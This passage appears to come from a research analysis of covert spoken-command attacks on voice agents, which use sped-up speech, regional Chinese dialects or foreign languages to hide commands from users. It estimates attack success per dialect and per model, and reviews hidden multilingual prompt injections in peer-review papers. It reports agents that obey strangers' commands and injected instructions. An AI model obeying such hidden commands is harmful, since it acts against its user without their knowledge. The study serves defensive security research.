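The closest thing to a matched test suggests that people and speech recognisers fail together as speech gets faster. *AIx Speed* (Kawamura and Rekimoto, 2023) compared 140 people who had attended high school in the United States with a recogniser built on the Wav2Vec2 network. Both transcribed recorded English sentences played at up to double speed. Both got worse as the speed rose above normal, and the correlation between the two declines was 0.9977.

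That correlation is less conclusive than it sounds, because it rests on a handful of speeds and compares the shapes of the two curves, ignoring their heights. If people's error rates were 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent and the machine's were 10, 20, 30 and 40, the correlation would be a perfect 1, and it would still be 1 if the two were swapped. The experiment shows that, up to double speed, neither people nor the machine got sharply worse while the other kept coping. It can't show which made fewer errors, and by the Edinburgh figures people only begin to have trouble at about double speed. Kawamura (2025) words the claim more cautiously in his dissertation, *AI-Guided Learning*, and limits it to the conditions tested.

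Kawamura and Rekimoto built a product on the assumption that people can follow accelerated speech whenever a recogniser can. Their software speeds up each small stretch of a recording as far as the recogniser can still follow. According to Kawamura, the average speed was about 1.3 times normal, and fifty people in a blind test rated the result above the same speech at a constant speed. The recogniser therefore seems to have difficulty in roughly the same places as people, whereas an attacker needs the places where they differ.

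Adolfi and colleagues tested several kinds of speech-recognition network on speech compressed or stretched by up to a factor of four and compared the results with published human data. People can follow such speech up to a factor of three or four, though with growing difficulty. The networks' accuracy followed a curve of the same shape and was lowest at both ends of the range.

Inserting silences into compressed speech helps human listeners understand it, but it did not help the networks, which all got worse as the silences grew. Adolfi and colleagues tested the full range of compression factors and piece lengths and found no recovery at any of them. They argue that this is a difference in kind, which more training data would not remove. The difference is no use to an attacker, because adding silences would make a command easier for the user to understand and harder for the voice agent.

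These networks predate the current audio-language models, and I doubt that their results settle the question for newer ones. The large versions of Whisper, for example, handled double speed when the small ones did not. The human limit seems to be one of timing and will change only with practice, while a machine's limit depends on its training. Jin and colleagues recommend training recognisers on more accelerated speech, which makes sense for serving people who talk fast, but it would also raise M(s) at high speeds without changing H(s). Ordinary product improvement may therefore open a gap even if none exists today.

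These studies do not yet show whether a current voice agent can follow speech that is too fast for its user. Attentive native listeners in a quiet room understand almost everything up to double speed, so acceleration in that range would not hide a command from them. Around triple speed they start to lose many more words, but the older networks fail there too. None of the studies reports a figure for current audio-language models at triple speed, let alone one for clips that people also transcribed. Nor did any test both people and models with a second voice talking over the clip, which is how the café customer and her phone would hear it.

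The 42.32 per cent from Liu and colleagues gives a rough minimum for the share of accelerated commands that the tested models recognised, since an agent can hardly follow a command it has not made out. The true share is probably higher, because the models would have recognised some commands without following them. But the benchmark did not test whether people could understand the clips. If most people could have, the result shows that agents obey fast speech from strangers, which is a problem in itself, but not that speed hides the commands from users.

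### An earlier use of speed to hide an instruction

*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) used acceleration on audio-language models a year before Liu and colleagues, as one of several disguises. Most work on audio jailbreaks had assumed that the attacker is the user, but *AUDIOJAILBREAK* also considered an attacker who can only play a sound after someone else has finished a request. The victim and other people in the room may hear the instruction, so the researchers tried speeding it up or hiding it in sound effects, music or harmless speech. They also wanted these disguises to get past automatic filters, many of which work on a transcript.

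Thirty English speakers, recruited online, took part in the listener test. They judged whether each clip contained no instruction, a harmful one, a harmless one, or one they could not make out ("unclear"). A few silent clips served as a check, and anyone who reported an instruction in them was excluded. Listeners answered "harmful" 77 per cent of the time for undisguised harmful requests and "unclear" 65 per cent of the time for the accelerated clips.

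An "unclear" answer means that the listener noticed an instruction but did not understand it, which is the aim of a semantic-confusion attack. The figure supports the idea that speed can produce this effect. However, about a third of the answers were something else, and some of those listeners may have understood. There were also only three clips of each kind. Participants were judging whether an instruction was harmful and were not asked to write down what they heard, so someone who caught half the words and could not decide might also have chosen "unclear". Music and sound effects disguised instructions better, and 90 per cent of answers for those clips were that there was no instruction at all.

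In the transcription test, Chen, Song and colleagues ran the clips through a large version of Whisper and used OpenAI's moderation service to score each transcript for harmful content, from 0 to 1. Undisguised clips of the kind played after a victim's request scored above 0.3. As the speed increased, the score for accelerated clips fell from 0.35 to 0.02, but the attack still succeeded every time. They take the drop to mean that the accelerated speech can no longer be transcribed correctly.

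A low score shows that the transcript looked harmless, most likely because it was wrong. If a large recogniser lost the words at the same speeds as the listeners did, this is another case of people and machines failing together. The targeted model, however, obeyed a command that Whisper apparently could not transcribe. The clips contained more than fast speech, so this result does not show that audio-language models hear fast speech better than recognisers do. The attackers, who had full access to the models, added a computed signal to each clip and adjusted it step by step, with no limit on its strength, until the model gave the answer they wanted. Some or all of the effect may come from that signal. The attacker in Liu and colleagues' experiments has no such access and could not compute it.

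The researchers also played their clips through a loudspeaker across a room and tested them on GPT-4o-Audio, a commercial model whose internals they could not see. They used undisguised clips in both tests, so they did not test accelerated speech in either setting.

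## Regional dialect

A user who misses a sped-up command would probably understand it if it were slower. Slowing down a command in a dialect she has never learned helps much less, because some of the words are new to her. A dialect attack therefore needs a model that can recognize dialect speech the user can't understand.

### Accent and dialect

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, whereas a dialect also has its own words and grammar. If a Londoner and a Glaswegian read the same newspaper aloud, their readings differ only in accent. A Yorkshire speaker who says "there's nowt left" is using a dialect word for "nothing", and a listener who doesn't know the word has to guess its meaning from the rest of the sentence.

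An accent alone does little to hide a command's meaning from the user, because most people get the gist of their own language in an unfamiliar accent. Many English dialects hide it little better, because they add only a few local words to a language the user already knows.

People call Sichuanese, Shanghainese and Cantonese dialects of Chinese, partly because their speakers share a country and a written standard. But someone from Beijing may understand much of spoken Sichuanese and almost no Cantonese.

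*Mutual intelligibility of Chinese dialects experimentally tested* (Tang and van Heuven, 2009) reports that linguists have recorded about 1,500 varieties of Chinese and usually sort most of them into eight groups. The deepest division is between Mandarin and the southern varieties, which include Yue (Cantonese), Wu (spoken around Shanghai) and Min (which includes Minnan, or Southern Min). By the common account, speakers of different Mandarin varieties partly understand one another but don't understand the southern varieties, most of which are not mutually intelligible either. Geography may be part of the reason, since travel was easy across the northern plains, while mountains kept southern communities apart.

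The border is blurred in places. Some varieties of Xiang, a southern group, share vocabulary with south-western Mandarin, and linguists disagree about which side Taiyuan speech belongs on.

Chinese words hardly change their endings, and the varieties differ little in word order, so most of the difficulty comes from pronunciation and vocabulary. Pronunciation often differs in regular ways, with one dialect using a certain sound where another uses a different one. A listener can pick up the pattern and recognise words she has never heard said that way, but this doesn't help her when the dialect uses a completely different word.

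### Testing what people understand

Tang and van Heuven measured how well listeners understand 15 Chinese dialects, first with ratings and then with tests. For the ratings, they played people a fable, "The North Wind and the Sun", in each dialect and asked them to rate how well they understood it. In 2009, they tested 15 listeners from each dialect area on words and sentences from all 15 dialects, covering 225 combinations of speaker and listener dialect.

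In the word test, listeners put each word into one of ten categories, such as body parts, plants or animals. In the sentence test, they translated one target word from each sentence into their own dialect. Recognising a word once makes it easier to recognise again, so the researchers could not play anyone the same word in two dialects and instead divided the material among listeners. Each combination of dialects received an average of 150 word answers and 60 sentence answers.

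People's opinions and their test scores were significantly correlated, and the researchers could predict both from the amount of shared vocabulary and the regularity of the sound differences. The test scores, especially those for sentences, matched the linguists' family tree better than the opinions did. So the family tree is a reasonable first guide to which dialects a listener won't understand, and anyone checking whether an attack clip is unintelligible should test listeners, not just ask them whether they understood.

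Both tests are relevant to the attack. Listeners get credit on the word test for a rough idea of the meaning, which may be enough to alarm a customer. The sentence test is closer to what she would hear in the café, where the surrounding words help her guess the ones she doesn't know.

The labels "language" and "dialect" are poor predictors of whether a listener will understand a speaker. *Mutual intelligibility between closely related languages in Europe* (Gooskens, van Heuven and colleagues, 2017) tested 1,833 educated listeners aged 18 to 33 on 16 official languages of the European Union. Each listener filled in the missing words of a spoken text in a language from the same family as their own, so a Spaniard might hear Portuguese but not Czech. Danish and Swedish are separate national languages, yet Danes on holiday in Sweden often speak Danish to Swedes, who answer in Swedish. Mandarin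 and Cantonese are both called Chinese, but by the usual account their speakers could not hold such a conversation.

### One clip, two listeners

A listener may understand a related language because it resembles her own ("inherited" intelligibility) or because she has come across it before ("acquired" intelligibility). To separate the two, Gooskens and colleagues also analysed a smaller group of listeners who had not studied the test language and had heard very little of it. In *How well can intelligibility of closely related languages in Europe be predicted*, Gooskens and van Heuven (2020) then compared possible explanations for intelligibility across 70 language combinations and found that exposure was the most important.

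This makes the family tree of dialects less useful to an attacker. Suppose two women from Beijing are at neighbouring tables when a loudspeaker plays a command in Cantonese. One has never been south, and the other spent her childhood holidays with a grandmother in Guangzhou. Both speak Beijing Mandarin, so the attacker cannot tell from their speech which of them understands Cantonese. The second woman will understand the command and may warn the first.

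Brief exposure to a closely related language can considerably improve a listener's or reader's understanding of it. Gooskens and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which Dutch students who had never learned Swedish could translate a substantial part of simple Swedish texts. A ten-hour course on the differences between the two languages improved their understanding considerably. A user who has recently moved to a new region may soon understand a local dialect that she could not follow when she arrived.

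Understanding also need not be equal in both directions. Tang and van Heuven define mutual intelligibility as an average:

mutual intelligibility = ½ × (how well A understands B + how well B understands A).

The average is useful for deciding how closely two dialects are related, but it can mislead when judging an attack. If speakers of dialect A understand 80 per cent of dialect B, and speakers of B understand 20 per cent of A, their mutual intelligibility is 50 per cent, even though a command in A would be well hidden from speakers of B and one in B would be obvious to speakers of A.

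Danes understand Swedish better than Swedes understand Danish, partly because of vocabulary. A room is *rum* in both languages, so a Dane recognises the Swedish word, but Danish also has *værelse*, which a Swede may not understand. Researchers have also cited Swedes' less positive attitudes towards Danish and differences in exposure. Portuguese speakers understand Spanish better than Spanish speakers understand Portuguese, possibly because Portuguese has more complicated vowels and its speakers swallow more syllables.

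In China, schooling and broadcasting produce a similar imbalance. Most people who grow up with a southern dialect also learn standard Mandarin, but people who grow up with Mandarin have much less reason to learn Shanghainese. An attacker could therefore hide a Shanghainese command from a Beijing user more easily than a Mandarin command from a Shanghai user. Users who speak only the standard language are the easiest targets for this attack.

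### Which dialects the models understand

The multiple-choice comprehension test by Yang and colleagues covers 19 regional varieties of Chinese, and guessing would score about 25 per cent. The table gives the accuracy of four systems on standard Mandarin and some dialects. The first three systems are end-to-end, and the last is a cascade of Whisper as the speech recogniser and Qwen2.5 as the text model.

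| Speech | Gemini-3-flash | Qwen2.5-Omni | GPT-Audio-mini | Whisper + Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mandarin | 98.0% | 87.4% | 74.1% | 81.5% |
| Dongbei (north-eastern Mandarin) | 98.0% | 88.3% | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Sichuan (south-western Mandarin) | 75.9% | 82.3% | 48.6% | 59.4% |
| Cantonese | 94.8% | 77.3% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| Shanghai | 63.8% | 66.4% | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Minnan | 55.3% | 37.0% | 33.4% | 44.9% |
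| Average of all 19 dialects | 83.5% | 78.6% | 55.6% | 62.6% |

All four systems did well on the north-eastern dialect and scored much lower on Shanghainese and Minnan. Three of the four did better on Cantonese than on Sichuanese, which is a kind of Mandarin, and Gemini's score was 19 points higher. These results hardly fit Yang and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy falls with distance from Mandarin, or their naming of Cantonese, along with Shanghainese, as a hard case. The systems probably did better on Cantonese because its large film and broadcasting industry has produced a lot of recorded speech, though the benchmark did not test this.

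Cantonese is the most useful dialect in the table for an attacker, because it sounds very different from Mandarin to a human listener but the models can readily understand it. A dialect close to the user's own would not hide the command, and the models understand little Minnan.

The large differences between dialects are more reliable than any individual score. Gemini scored exactly 98 per cent on more than twenty of the languages and dialects in the benchmark, including Icelandic, Nepali and Mesopotamian Arabic. That many identical scores are unlikely to be a coincidence, and the paper does not explain them. Other scores are far below chance, such as GPT-Audio-mini's 2 per cent on Yoruba, and some of these may be low because the model failed to give valid answers. Four text models given Whisper's transcripts of Shanghainese scored from 13.6 to 41.5 per cent.

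Models show a similar gap between formal and regional Arabic. GPT-Audio-mini answered 88 per cent of questions correctly in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, but only 34 per cent in Moroccan Arabic. Gemini's accuracy fell from 94 to 70 per cent. If an attacker used Moroccan Arabic to confuse a user from elsewhere, the voice agent might misunderstand it too.

Yang and colleagues argue that end-to-end models understand Chinese dialects better because a transcript loses tone, stress and other cues. In their example, a speech recogniser transcribed the word "Eskimos" in a Cantonese passage as meaningless characters that sounded similar, and used different characters for it in the answer. The text model failed to match the two and chose "Norwegians", while an end-to-end model answered correctly. A similar error in the name of a contact or an application could make an attacker's command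 fail.

Qwen2.5-Omni beat Whisper combined with Qwen2.5 by an average of 16 points on Chinese dialects, but replacing Whisper with a newer Qwen recogniser, while keeping the same text model, closed about ten points of that gap. On regional Arabic, Whisper and Qwen2.5 did better, averaging 62 per cent against 52 for the best open end-to-end model. The speech a system was trained on therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it makes a transcript.

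Background noise reduces all of these figures. When the researchers added loud white noise, the average accuracy of four open models on Chinese dialects fell by 8 to 13 points. One of them, Fun-Audio-Chat, fell from 80 to 62 per cent on Sichuanese. White noise contains no words, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would do if the customer were talking at the same time.

### Training helps the model but not the user

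A recogniser trained on dialect recordings can learn that a local word means the same as a standard one, so the language model behind it receives a sentence it can already interpret.

When Yang and colleagues changed the recogniser but kept the same text model, accuracy rose from 58.5 to 80.9 per cent on the Henan dialect and from 29.8 to 54.5 per cent on Shanghainese. It fell slightly on major languages and on rarer foreign ones, so the new recogniser was not better at everything. The results give an idea of how much training material might matter, but they can't isolate its effect because the two recognisers also differ in other ways.

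Jin and colleagues changed the training directly, though with accents instead of dialects. They fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on part of their own collection, which contains less than four hours of speech, and its word error rate fell from 13.5 to 4.5 per cent. Some of the gain must come from training data that included the test speakers' voices and technical vocabulary. An earlier round of training on a large collection of accented English had raised the error rate to 15.8 per cent, so training on more varied speech does not necessarily make a recogniser better at the speech it will be used on.

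People and models can both get better at understanding a dialect after a few hours of the right material. But a developer has to train the model only once to change every phone that runs it, while each user has to learn the dialect herself. After an overnight update, a user's phone may understand a dialect that she still does not. Developers could not block dialect speech without also shutting out the people who speak it.

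### A user in Beijing

As with fast speech, the chance that the model understands a command and the user doesn't is M × (1 − H), where M is the model's probability of understanding it and H is the user's. This formula assumes that the two events are independent.

Suppose that the café is in Beijing, that the customer knows only Mandarin, and that her agent runs on Qwen2.5-Omni. The attacker is choosing between Cantonese and Minnan. The model's scores on these were 77.3 and 37.0 per cent, but they include lucky guesses. If the model either understands a question or guesses evenly among four answers, the share it understands is

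M = (score − 25) / 75,

with the score in per cent. This gives M = 0.70 for Cantonese and 0.16 for Minnan.

If the customer understands neither dialect, H is zero for both, and the share of commands that only the model understands is 70 per cent in Cantonese and 16 per cent in Minnan. The Minnan share is lower because the model understands less Minnan. Even if the customer understood a fifth of Cantonese commands and no Minnan, the Cantonese share would still be 56 per cent.

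With a dialect closer to the user's own, the problem is instead that she understands too much of it. M is 0.84 for north-eastern Mandarin, but if we assume she understands nine commands out of ten, only about 8 per cent would reach the model without her understanding them.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the model. Minnan was nearly useless against one agent, but Gemini's score on it gives M = 0.40, so Gemini would follow it two times in five. The user can matter even more. For the woman with the grandmother in Guangzhou, the chance with Cantonese is close to zero with any model, because she would understand it.

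These percentages are for understanding long passages, not for obeying one-sentence commands. Nobody played the same clips to Beijing listeners, so treating M and H as independent is another assumption. A Cantonese sentence with many words close to Mandarin would probably be easier to understand for both the customer and a model trained mostly on Mandarin.

### When the dialect comes from a speech generator

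Recording native speakers of 19 dialects is expensive, so Yang and colleagues generated the speech. A language model first rewrote each Mandarin text with local vocabulary, and a speech generator, instructed to use the dialect, then read it aloud. Without the rewriting, the generator would produce only standard Mandarin in a local accent, which a Beijing listener would understand much more easily than the dialect. But a language model that knows a dialect poorly may choose words that no local person would use.

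The researchers had two native linguists check 500 samples, and the linguists accepted 92.4 per cent of them. The researchers also collected 300 recordings of real speakers in five dialects, and models' scores on the real and synthetic speech correlated at 0.83. For major languages, replacing human recordings with synthetic ones changed accuracy by less than two points on average.

None of this shows that the synthetic dialects are as strong as real ones. Two linguists are unlikely to be native speakers of all 19 dialects between them. The correlation would stay high even if the synthetic speech were milder throughout, because it only measures whether models found the same material relatively hard in both versions. The test on major languages is weak evidence about dialects, because a generator has far fewer examples of dialects to learn from.

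One of the quality checks may have made the speech easier for machines to recognise. The researchers ran the synthetic clips through several recognisers and regenerated or removed those with too many transcription errors. This catches garbled audio, but it also removes clear dialect speech that the recognisers can't follow. The remaining clips are ones that recognisers can transcribe, and the newer Qwen recogniser was used both in this check and in the systems under test. The real value of M for someone who speaks strong local dialect may therefore be lower than the table's figure.

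The agents that Liu and colleagues tested followed dialect commands in 56.18 per cent of trials on average, and these commands were synthetic too. Liu and colleagues do not say which dialects they used or describe rewriting the commands with local words. If the speech generator mostly produced standard Chinese with a regional accent, the commands were easier for the agents to follow than real dialect would have been, and many users would have understood them. If it produced a dialect that nobody speaks, listeners from any region might fail to understand it. Recordings by native speakers would remove this doubt, especially if listeners from the same region and from elsewhere transcribed them.

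## Foreign-language speech

A user who knows only English may understand almost none of a clearly recorded Portuguese command. With fast speech and dialect, changes that make a command harder for the user to understand also tend to make it harder for the model. Translation avoids most of this problem because the attacker can use standard speech at a normal pace, in a language the model's developers meant it to support.

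### How large the gap can be

The chance that the model understands a command and the user doesn't is again M × (1 − H). If the user knows none of the language, H is close to zero and the chance is roughly M. The comprehension test by Yang and colleagues estimates M for ten major languages, including English and Mandarin, and for 81 less common ones. The "understood" columns in the table show scores corrected for lucky guesses, using the same formula as for dialects.

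| System | Major languages: score | Major languages: understood | Less common languages: score | Less common languages: understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 94.3% | 92% | 84.6% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.9% | 80% | 40.2% | 20% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 84.8% | 80% | 43.3% | 24% |
| Whisper + Qwen2.5 | 83.7% | 78% | 48.1% | 31% |
| GPT-Audio-mini | 83.6% | 78% | 53.6% | 38% |

If the customer's phone runs on Qwen2.5-Omni, about 80 per cent of commands in a major foreign language would reach the model without her understanding them. For the Beijing user, the figures were 70 per cent for Cantonese and 16 per cent for Minnan. An attacker might prefer a rare language because fewer bystanders know it, but most of these models understand little of it either. Gemini appears to be an exception, but its identical scores are unexplained.

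Liu and colleagues found that the agents they tested followed foreign-language commands in 72.36 per cent of trials on average, more often than dialect or sped-up ones, which fits this account. But they do not name the foreign language. They report their volunteers' sex, age and hearing, but not which languages the volunteers knew.

Translation also gives the model clear speech only if the translator and the synthetic voice are both good. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners*, Ogunremi, Jurafsky and colleagues (2026) used machine translation to put English questions into 22 other languages and speech generators to read them aloud. Native speakers rated how much they understood from 1 to 5. The average was 4.9 for Spanish and 4.6 for Portuguese, but only 2.9 for Japanese and 2.4 for Hebrew. Each language had 20 samples and sometimes only two raters, so small differences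 mean little. Still, the Hebrew speakers found much of the speech hard to follow, and a model would probably struggle with it too. When language experts checked the translations for the final test set, they edited 72 per cent of them.

### One model for many languages

A multilingual model can use one audio encoder for all its languages, rather than a separate recogniser for each, because languages share many of their sounds. Training also tends to give sentences with the same meaning similar internal vectors, whatever the language, because they need similar answers. The tool call has the same form in every language. A request to share a location can therefore produce the same call in Portuguese as in English.

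*Exploring Fine-Tuning of Large Audio Language Models for Spoken Language Understanding* (2025) gives some evidence of this sharing. The study trained a model on French and tested it on eleven languages that were not in its training data. Adding 2 to 10 per cent of the available French speech improved results in those languages by an average of 20 to 33 per cent, compared with training on text alone. Some of what the model learned about getting from French sounds to meanings evidently applied to the other languages. Developers can also encourage this sharing by alternating matching spoken sentences from different languages within a single training sequence, as in *Cross-Lingual Interleaving for Speech Language Models* (2025).

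The model also has to work out which language it is hearing, and it can do this explicitly or implicitly. Whisper does it explicitly. It first predicts a label for the language L,

L* = the L with the highest p(L | sound),

and then writes the words that are most probable given the sound and that label. A model without this step can still weigh up the languages, because by the rules of probability

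p(words | sound) = Σ p(L | sound) × p(words | sound, L),

where the sum runs over all languages. The model never has to calculate the separate terms. It only has to learn the total on the left.

When a customer speaks English over a Portuguese command, a recogniser that gives each stretch of sound a single language label has to choose one language for both voices. If it chooses English, it may turn the Portuguese into garbled English or drop it, while with Portuguese it may transcribe the customer's request less accurately. An end-to-end model need not make that choice. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, took its audio encoder from Whisper, but Whisper's language label comes from the part that writes the transcript.

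Many bilingual people change languages mid-sentence, and developers want their products to understand them when they do. An agent that serves these people can't treat a change of language as a sign that a stranger has started talking.

Direct evidence on overlapping languages is scarce. Yang and colleagues tested loud white noise, which cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the major languages from 84.9 to 75.9 per cent and Fun-Audio-Chat's from 84.8 to 65.7 per cent. On the less common languages, the noise brought both models close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues did overlap the foreign command with a user's speech, and their high success rate shows that the agent could often still pick up enough of the command to use it.

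### Obeying a command in another language

The customer is talking to her phone in English, so the attack also requires the agent to accept an instruction in a different language from the rest of the conversation.

Switching between Chinese and English seems to make little difference to models' accuracy. *HPSU* (2025), a benchmark of speech understanding, tested models on Chinese recordings, once with Chinese prompts and once with English ones, and average accuracy differed by no more than 2 per cent. However, this is an easy case, because Chinese and English are among the languages that developers support best.

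Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Do What I Say*, had people record instructions in 11 European languages. In one test, models had to translate recorded English speech, following an instruction in the target language. Qwen2.5-Omni's translations had an average quality score of 80.2 with typed instructions and 68.6 with spoken ones. Phi-4's score fell from 75.8 to 57.8.

Qwen2.5-Omni's performance fell most on Czech, Dutch and Swedish. Unclear recordings are an unlikely explanation, because Whisper transcribed the instructions in these languages with word error rates of 13 to 26 per cent. Züfle and colleagues conclude that the model had trouble following intelligible instructions. Whisper's transcripts can't show exactly what Qwen2.5-Omni recognised, but the encoder the two models share makes this conclusion more plausible. An attacker's command could therefore fail even in a language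 that the agent recognises.

Ogunremi and colleagues gave the models only a spoken question, with no typed prompt, which is closer to how people use a voice agent. Another language model compared each answer with one from a cascade of Whisper and a multilingual text model. The three open models lost to the cascade overall, but did better in the languages they explicitly support. Three of the four commercial models beat the cascade. The judging was rough, however. The judge model agreed with native speakers 76 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni's answers, but only 52 per cent of the time on those of GPT-Audio, the commercial model it ranked first.

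After Ogunremi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on their synthetic questions, the trained model won 60 per cent of comparisons with the original. An update can therefore give an attacker new languages to use, just as it can give them new dialects.

If a voice agent answered an attacker in Portuguese, a user who doesn't speak Portuguese would still know that something was wrong. Developers are working on ways to control the language of the reply, for reasons unrelated to attacks. *Efficient Training for Cross-lingual Speech Language Models* (2026) describes a system that can be spoken to in one language and told to answer in another, and it rarely replies in the wrong one. An agent that always answered in its user's language would be more convenient, but the user would no longer be alerted by a reply in a foreign language.

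Changing the language can also affect whether a model refuses a request. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Feng, Liang and colleagues, lists spoken language, along with accent and emotion, among the features of speech that researchers vary to test a model's safety behaviour.

### Hidden instructions in academic papers

The closest parallel in text is an instruction that a language model can read but a human reader can't. Researchers have tested this on academic papers, because some reviewers give the papers to a chatbot and have it write the review. *Give a Positive Review Only*, a study of such attacks, cites recent reports that some papers contained hidden instructions meant to win them favourable reviews.

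Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, used the same trick to catch reviewers who had a chatbot write their reviews. They hid an instruction in a paper's PDF telling the chatbot to include a particular phrase, then searched the review for it. In one version, the instruction was in French, in small print. They preferred a language that few people use but models can read, but the models did not support many such languages. An attacker choosing a rare language for a spoken command is also limited to those the voice agent understands.

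The French instruction worked poorly when the chatbot had to reproduce exact words. It failed with rare technical terms, probably because the terms changed in translation. When the instruction set the opening phrase of the review, only 34 to 40 per cent of reviews began with wording at least 80 per cent similar to it. An invented citation (a surname and a year) generally worked much better than either.

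*Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss, 2025) compares hidden instructions in four languages. The researchers made five versions of each of 484 papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference. One was unchanged, and each of the others contained a hidden instruction in a different language (English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic) to reject the paper and give it a low score. An open Llama 3 model then scored every version out of ten and recommended whether to accept it.

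| Language of the instruction | Average change in score | Papers given a harsher decision |
|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% |

The Arabic instruction changed the decision on 37 per cent of papers, but it made nearly as many decisions milder as harsher, so the model was probably not obeying it. Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model had less training in following Arabic instructions. A poor machine translation could also explain the result, or the software that extracted the text from the PDFs may have garbled the Arabic, as such software sometimes does with right-to-left writing.

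The instructions were in white text on a white page, so readers would not have seen them in any language. The experiment therefore tests whether a model obeys foreign instructions, but not how well a foreign language hides them, and it used only one model. Written instructions are also easier to check than speech, because a suspicious reader who finds them can copy them into a translator. The café customer would have had to record the voice.

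*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a smaller test on Google's Gemini 2.0. An automated search had found English instructions that got the model to reveal a passport number, and the researchers translated these into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation made 74 per cent of the instructions less successful, though it improved some of the weak ones, especially in Chinese.

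The search had picked the best English wordings because they worked on Gemini, so almost any rewriting, even a paraphrase in English, would probably have made them worse. The weak wordings had more room to improve. This result therefore doesn't show that Gemini is more likely to follow instructions in English.

### What translation leaves recognisable

Surnames are much the same in French and English, which may be why the invented citation worked so well for Rao and colleagues. In a café, though, names are a problem for the attacker. To send a message, the agent needs a recipient and perhaps an application name, and the customer may recognise both even if she understands nothing else in the sentence.

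Users who don't speak the language can recognize less in some commands than in others. In Liu and colleagues' test cases, a command to switch off a burglar alarm needs no names, whereas one to upload a confidential report has to include a web address. Spoken numbers can be hard to recognize, since the Portuguese "sete" sounds little like "seven", but they are among the first words that tourists and language students learn.

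Cognates, words in different languages that share an origin, also reveal some of the meaning. An English speaker might recognise "location" in the Portuguese *localização*, and a Spanish speaker would recognise far more of the sentence. Borrowed words can help even when the languages are unrelated, as with the Japanese *messēji*, taken from the English "message".

Some users partly know the foreign language. Someone who last studied French at school may be unable to follow a French conversation but still know the words for "send", "money" and "telephone". Commands to a phone are short and use many such everyday words, so an attacker who knows that a user struggles with foreign-language films or news may be too confident that the user won't understand a command. If the user gets the gist of three commands in ten, the chance that only Qwen2.5-Omni understands a command falls from 80 to 56 per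 cent.

People can recognise a word in foreign-language speech without getting the gist. A customer who hears "WhatsApp" in the middle of some Portuguese will probably assume that somebody is talking about WhatsApp.

### The café, the airport and the bilingual home

As with dialects, the attacker can't tell from the customer's speech which other languages she understands. If he plays the same command to many people and doesn't care whose phone carries it out, he only needs a language that most of them don't know.

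The people around her matter too. If each of n bystanders has a probability q of knowing the language, and these probabilities are independent, the chance that none of them knows it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If one person in twenty knows the language, the chance that none of ten bystanders in a café knows it is about 60 per cent, and for fifty people around an airport gate it is about 8 per cent. People who share a language tend to sit together, which makes it more likely that nobody near a particular customer knows it. A bystander who does know it must still hear the command over other noise, realise that it is meant for someone's phone and speak up in time.

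An airport has more people who could understand the speech and expose the attack, but they have less reason to pay attention, because travellers expect to hear foreign languages there, including from loudspeakers. A café in the centre of a large city may be similar. In a village café where everyone knows each other, a recorded voice in Portuguese would make people turn round, whether or not they understood it.

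In a bilingual home, an agent restricted to its owners' languages would have to accept both, but the family would understand an attack in either one. The attacker therefore needs a third language, which would sound strange in the home unless it came from a television. A family watching a Korean film with subtitles already has a reason to ignore Korean speech, and their voice agent may be listening in the same room.

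## What listeners notice and what they understand

A family watching a Korean film might miss a spoken command because nobody in the room knows Korean, or because they are absorbed in the film. Psychologists have studied the second cause, inattention, since the 1950s, and their results affect how to interpret any test of whether people understand an attack.

### Following one voice

Selective attention means following one sound and leaving the others in the background. People can attend to only one source at a time, according to *The influence of complex classroom noise on auditory selective attention* (2025), so in a crowded room they switch between sources. They may switch on purpose, or because a siren goes off or somebody calls their name.

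Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, tested what people take in from a voice they are ignoring. His listeners wore headphones and heard a different recorded passage in each ear. They had to repeat one passage aloud as it played, which they did easily, but afterwards they could say almost nothing about the other.

In one test, Cherry changed the ignored passage from English to German partway through. One listener, asked which language it had been in, did not know but assumed it was English, and others answered similarly. In another test, everyone who heard normal speech in the ignored ear recognised it as speech, but nobody could quote a word of it or say definitely that it was English. Listeners nearly always noticed a change from a man's voice to a woman's. When the ignored speech was played backwards, a few found it odd and others took it for normal speech.

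Based on these results, the café customer would probably notice that somebody was speaking and whether it was a man or a woman, but might not notice that the language was Portuguese. She might also miss the command if it were in English. So when a busy listener fails to understand a foreign-language command, the language may not be the reason.

Cherry's headphones kept the two voices apart, but in a café both voices reach both ears. In *Neural Systems Involved When Attending to a Speaker*, people in a brain scanner followed a woman's voice while a man was also speaking. They answered questions about the man's statements more accurately than chance, even when each ear received both voices. Five other people, relying only on general knowledge, scored between 39 and 49 per cent, no better than guessing, so the listeners must have picked up something from the man's voice.

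The customer also has an easier task than Cherry's listeners did. Like them, she is talking, but she already knows what she wants to say and doesn't have to listen to anyone while she says it. If the other voice catches her interest, she can turn to it quickly. A 2015 review, *The cocktail-party problem revisited*, reports that attention can shift in as little as 100 to 200 milliseconds.

Fast speech gives listeners less time to shift their attention to it. *Multi-talker background and semantic priming effect* describes a 1984 experiment by Eich, who found signs that listeners had processed the meaning of words in the ear they were ignoring, but the words came at only 85 a minute. Wood and colleagues got the same result at that pace and found no effect at 170 words a minute, which is closer to normal speech. They concluded that the slow pace had let listeners switch attention to the other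 ear without disrupting their main task. A busy customer might therefore miss an accelerated command that she could easily follow if she were listening. This could happen well below triple speed, the rate at which attentive people start to lose many words.

### Names and other words that get through

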